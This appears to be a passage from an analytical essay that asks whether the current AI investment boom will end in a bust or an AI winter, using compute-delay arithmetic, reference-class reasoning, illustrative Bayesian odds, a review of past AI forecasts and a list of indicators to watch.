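A rough calculation can combine these effects. Suppose a laboratory has been quadrupling its compute every year, and better methods make each unit of compute six times as useful every year (Epoch AI's main estimate). Its effective compute then grows 576-fold in two years. Now suppose that during a two-year bust its compute only doubles, and only because machines get cheaper.

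| Yearly gain from better methods | Growth in effective compute over two years | Share of normal progress, on a logarithmic scale | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times, as before | 72-fold | 67% | About 8 months |
| 3 times, because there are fewer experiments | 18-fold | 45% | About 13 months |

A delay of 8 to 13 months would slow progress markedly, but for most users the models would keep getting better. This result assumes steady budgets. If laboratories had to cut their compute, the delay would be longer, and some researchers would leave.

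Whether a financial bust causes a capability stall depends more on how long funding is scarce than on how far share prices fall. AI shares fell steeply in November 2026, but the fall lasted only weeks. A funding drought of three or more years is the kind of bust most likely to cause a stall, because it would outlast even Anthropic's cash in the example above, and most of the cheap second-hand chips would be obsolete by then.

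## How much should these differences change a forecast based on past cycles?

Today's AI systems have large revenue, many users and broad abilities, which makes a bust somewhat less likely than past cycles suggest. Nobody can say precisely how much less likely, because that depends on how often earlier booms had the same features, and AI has had too few booms to estimate this. In the past, people have both overestimated and underestimated the importance of such differences.

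### The outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls leading a team that was writing a school textbook on judgement in the 1970s. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long the rest would take, and the answers centred on two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. About 40 per cent had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert's own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's, but the book took another eight years.

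The team had taken the inside view, forecasting from the details of its own plan. The outside view starts from how often an outcome occurred (the base rate) in a set of comparable past cases (the reference class). *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. *This Time Is Different* (Reinhart and Rogoff, 2009) describes the same mistake in finance. Over eight centuries of financial crises, lenders and governments repeatedly persuaded themselves that the old rules no longer applied to them.

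Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies this reasoning to AI. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that from the outside the current boom looked like earlier ones, when people also pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations of things machines could not do before. He thought the right test was how far a result such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, exceeded the results that had impressed people in the past. He makes the same complaint about predictions of mass unemployment in *On Economic Singularity*. Hanson has felt the excitement of a boom himself. He wrote in Reason that he left graduate school in physics during the 1980s wave and spent nine years researching AI.

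The argument for the present boom rests more on company accounts and scaling laws than on demonstrations, which partly answers Hanson. He was also mostly discussing when AI would match people at everything, which he put at least a century away. A boom can survive without human-level AI if customers find existing systems worth the price.

### What counts as a comparable case

Kahneman said the outside view works only if the forecaster chooses the reference class properly. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, complains that people ignore this condition and use the term for much weaker methods, including a general distrust of anything that sounds strange. A reference class needs many cases that closely resemble the new one. A few loosely similar cases make an analogy, which can be useful but deserves less weight. By that standard, AI's past cycles are an analogy, since there have been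 only two or three, with different funders and methods.

*Multitudinous outside views* adds that choosing a reference class already requires some theory of how the world works. To predict a dictator's lifespan, for example, one can compare him with other dictators of small countries, or only with those who have nuclear weapons and know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his programme, a class with no other members. Forecasts about AI have the same problem. About half of the sharp industry-wide share price rises in "Bubbles for Fama" ended in a crash, but that is a base rate for share prices and doesn't bear directly on an AI winter.

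Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and a former technology journalist, gives a reason to treat this boom separately from earlier ones. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) recalls that fads such as big data came and went while companies joined more and more computers into single vast machines. In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin because its makers used more data and compute than anyone had before, and progress sped up from there. If Clark is right, more compute now makes AI systems more capable, which it hardly did for the programs Lighthill examined. Clark has a financial interest in this being true, but the record of scaling laws mostly supports him. That record is much weaker evidence about whether investors will get their money back.

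The two sides are closer than they sound. Kahneman calls the base rate an anchor for further adjustments, and Kokotajlo likes reference classes where good ones exist, so the remaining disagreement is about how much to adjust.

### How one difference changes the odds

Suppose the chance of a bust is two in three before one looks at anything special about this boom. The figure is purely illustrative. Now suppose that large measured revenue appeared in half of the past booms that bust and in 80 per cent of those that did not. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

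new odds = old odds × (frequency among busts / frequency among other booms) = 2 × (0.5 / 0.8) = 1.25

Odds of 1.25 to 1 are a chance of about 56 per cent. The same result comes from counting 300 imaginary booms, of which 200 bust. Large revenue appears in 100 of the busts and in 80 of the 100 booms that don't bust. So 100 of the 180 booms with large revenue bust, or about 56 per cent.

A feature that sounds decisive moved the forecast by only 11 percentage points, and it would not have moved it at all if it had been equally common in both groups. Historians of booms and busts therefore need to study booms that ended well, but most studies leave them out. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compare this to finding that champion racehorses eat mostly oats and grains without checking what the losers eat. They examine 58 major innovations from 1850 to 1970, including some that never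 set off a bubble. They conclude that bubbles are more likely when nobody knows who will profit from a technology, when investors can buy shares in companies that do little else, when a persuasive story aligns people's beliefs, and when many of the investors are novices. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let the public buy shares in a large company that does little besides AI.

Growth in revenue deserves caution because, as one of their cases shows, it can be very fast shortly before a bust. In February 2000 the head of the online toy shop eToys said that its revenue was rising by 40 per cent a month. The company was worth $7.7 billion, about 257 times its 1999 revenue of $30 million. Its shares fell from $86 to 9 cents, and it closed in March 2001. Anthropic's price of roughly 24 times its annualised revenue is far easier to justify, and its sales are thousands of times larger than eToys's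 were, but its fast growth does not rule out a bust.

Differences that make a bust more likely also count, and leaving them out would make the forecast too reassuring. Today's data-centre builders, for example, have borrowed heavily. If heavy borrowing appeared in 60 per cent of busts and 30 per cent of other booms, and had no connection with revenue, it would double the odds of a bust from 1.25 to 2.5 to 1. The chance of a bust would then be 71 per cent, higher than the starting estimate.

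### Revenue, usage and generality overlap

Defenders of the boom usually cite revenue, usage and generality as separate reasons for confidence. Multiplying the odds of a bust by 0.5/0.8 once for each feature is correct only if, both among busts and among other booms, having one feature makes the others no more likely. The result would be a 33 per cent chance of a bust.

In practice these differences occur together. A general model attracts more users, some of them pay, and that revenue buys compute for a better model. Claude Code raised Anthropic's usage and revenue in the same months, so treating the two as separate evidence is close to counting the same success twice.

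To allow for this, a forecaster has to estimate how common each feature is among booms that have the features already counted. Suppose that 80 per cent of the large-revenue booms that bust also have wide usage, compared with 90 per cent of those that do not bust. Usage then multiplies the odds of a bust by 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, instead of 0.63. If generality appears in 90 per cent of the busts that have both other features and in 95 per cent of the other booms that have both, it multiplies the odds by only 0.95.

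| Evidence | Odds of a bust | Chance of a bust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Revenue alone | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| All three, always found together | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| All three, mostly found together | 1.05 to 1 | 51% |
| All three, independent | 0.49 to 1 | 33% |

These percentages are less exact than they look, because the frequencies behind them are invented. If large revenue might have appeared in anything from 40 to 70 per cent of busts and from 60 to 90 per cent of other booms, then the chance of a bust given large revenue is between 47 and 70 per cent, and at the upper end a bust is slightly more likely than it seemed before counting revenue.

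The starting point is just as uncertain. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for very small samples, estimates the chance that a boom ends in a bust as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of past busts and n the number of past booms. If only the 1980s boom counts, the estimate is two in three. Adding the earlier boom changes it to three in four (odds of 3 to 1) if the 1970s were an AI winter, or one in two (odds of 1 to 1) if Haigh is right that they were not. This dispute among historians changes the forecast more than large revenue does in the example.

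### How earlier forecasters did

Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old AI predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and put the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But Muehlhauser found that people exaggerate how optimistic the field was. A magazine in 1970 quoted Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and Minsky denied saying it. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 42 per cent thought it would take more than 50. The period's most famous quotations therefore make its forecasters look worse than they were.

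The optimists of the 1980s mostly promised useful products. Muehlhauser's collection has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. Forecasts of AI sales in 1990 were precise enough to score, and were far too high.

Several leading researchers doubted the boom while it was still growing. In 1982, two years before the conference panel on an "AI winter", Patrick Winston told Fortune he feared that "romantic expectations" would end in great disappointment. In 1984, Minsky and Roger Schank argued in the same magazine that expert systems used programming techniques about 20 years old, which cheaper computers had merely made practical. They were right, but the industry had its best years after these warnings.

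Earlier sceptics had a mixed record. Muehlhauser thinks the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was largely right in 1965 about the limits of then-current methods, and for roughly the right reasons. Muehlhauser found the librarian Mortimer Taube's 1961 book unpersuasive, partly because it misapplied a mathematical theorem. Dreyfus did better because he explained what the existing programs lacked, and that explanation is more useful than knowing that a critic was pessimistic.

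A new round of warnings began in May 2018 with Piekniewski's *AI winter is well on its way* (2018). He thought deep learning had been oversold, above all for self-driving cars. VentureBeat carried the article as *The AI winter is well on its way* (2018). Its evidence included a drop in the AI researcher Andrew Ng's tweets, from 0.8 a day in 2016 to under 0.3. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) listed the years for which car makers had promised full autonomy: 2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford.

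The sceptics were right to doubt those dates, but Piekniewski was wrong to extend the failure to the whole field. In *AI winter*, Piekniewski (October 2018) dismissed the idea that people would train software instead of writing it. He expected the idea to collapse as expert systems had, but language models are software of that kind. He also noted that the video game Montezuma's Revenge was still unsolved, then added three days later that OpenAI had apparently solved it.

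Others drew similar conclusions from real weaknesses. Yoshua Bengio said at a conference in December 2019 that machines learned "in a very narrow way", and Mind Matters (2019) took this and similar remarks as an admission that the AI boom would soon end. Hanson said in a podcast interview that a cyclical view of AI pointed to a possible new bust. *Press/Media on Robin Hanson* dates the interview to 24 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

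People who trusted the revenue did better this time. *AI Winter Sets In*, a newsletter article from about 2019, reported little sign of a winter and cited significant revenue as one reason. In Bayesian Investor's *Another AI Winter?* (2019), the blogger Peter McCluskey gave a 10 per cent chance of a clear overall decline in AI over the next five years or so, a 40 per cent chance of clearly no decline, and a 50 per cent chance of an ambiguous result. He also offered to bet that researchers would spend more on compute in 2024 than in 2019. Spending rose by a huge margin, and AI clearly did not decline.

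All these forecasts concerned the same boom, so they amount to little more than one test of the two approaches, however many people made them. People also tend to remember the bets that succeeded. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes people he knew who staked their careers on AI about a decade ago, which he thought was a bad bet until it succeeded enormously. Fewer journalists write about the equally sincere people who made the same bet in 1984.

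Many recent forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found the same problem in most of the old forecasts he tried to check. In late 2025 the economist Storm expected enthusiasm for AI spending to pop "rather sooner than later", but gave no deadline. Goldman (2025), in *We’re not in an ‘AI winter’*, quotes one consultant who called the moment "early spring" and another who did not expect a repeat of the dot-com bust. Yoon, in *2026 Predictions*, made a more specific forecast of a market correction during 2026 that would slow data centres without bringing an AI winter, because he did not think data centres were the main limit on research. The correction came in November, and it is too early to judge the rest.

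### What to watch

An observation helps settle the argument only if one side expects it much more than the other does. Share prices are poor evidence because both sides expect them to swing. Chip shares fell 13 per cent in the first three weeks of November 2025 and then bounced back, according to The Economist's *How to spot a bubble*. Share prices can also fall for reasons that have little to do with the business. *Updating our AI bubble call*, by econjared, notes that insiders often sell when the usual restrictions on their shares end, about six months after a listing, which would be May 2027 for Anthropic.

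The thresholds below are matters of judgement, but fixing them in advance makes it harder for either side to explain away the result.

| Observation | Date | The boom is holding | A bust is more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's net revenue retention, at prices that cover all its operating costs | Third-quarter results, about November 2027 | Above 120% | Below 100% |
| Capex plans of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta for 2028 | Annual results, early 2028 | At or above 2027 | At least 25% below 2027 |
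| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability | End of 2027 | Falls to a third or less in a year | Falls by less than half in a year |
| Paid research posts at the leading laboratories | End of 2028 | At or above the level of end-2026 | At least 20% lower |

Retention is the most informative of the four because it shows whether customers still want the product after using it through another budget cycle. High retention means little if Anthropic sells below cost, so the company should also be making an operating profit after share-based pay. Retention could fall steeply from today's 900 per cent and still indicate a healthy business if it stayed above 120 per cent. If the chance of such a result is 70 per cent without a bust and 40 per cent before one, seeing it would cut the odds of a bust from 1.25:1 to 0.71:1, a 42 per cent chance.

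Rising capex plans are weak evidence of a lasting boom because they are almost as likely before a bust, as the chip makers' spending in 2000 suggests. A deep cut would be much stronger evidence of a bust, particularly if it continued into 2029. An earlier indication will come in early 2027, when the companies are due to release their first detailed plans for that year. Analysts expect a total of about $1 trillion, so a total below the roughly $730 billion planned for 2026 would be a serious warning.

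The compute measure tests for a capability stall. If it fell by less than half, the decline would be far slower than Epoch AI's sixfold estimate, and better methods would no longer make up for much of a budget freeze. Laboratories rarely publish their compute, so any single estimate is doubtful. The comparison also needs tests that the best models have not already mastered.

The number of paid research posts is the closest measure of an AI winter. Professional society membership and conference attendance are worse measures because they can grow during a winter, as SIGART's membership did in the 1970s. But the number of posts is becoming harder to interpret, because laboratories might hire fewer people as AI does more of the research. A fall in posts would suggest a winter if spending on experiments also fell, and automation if that spending kept rising.
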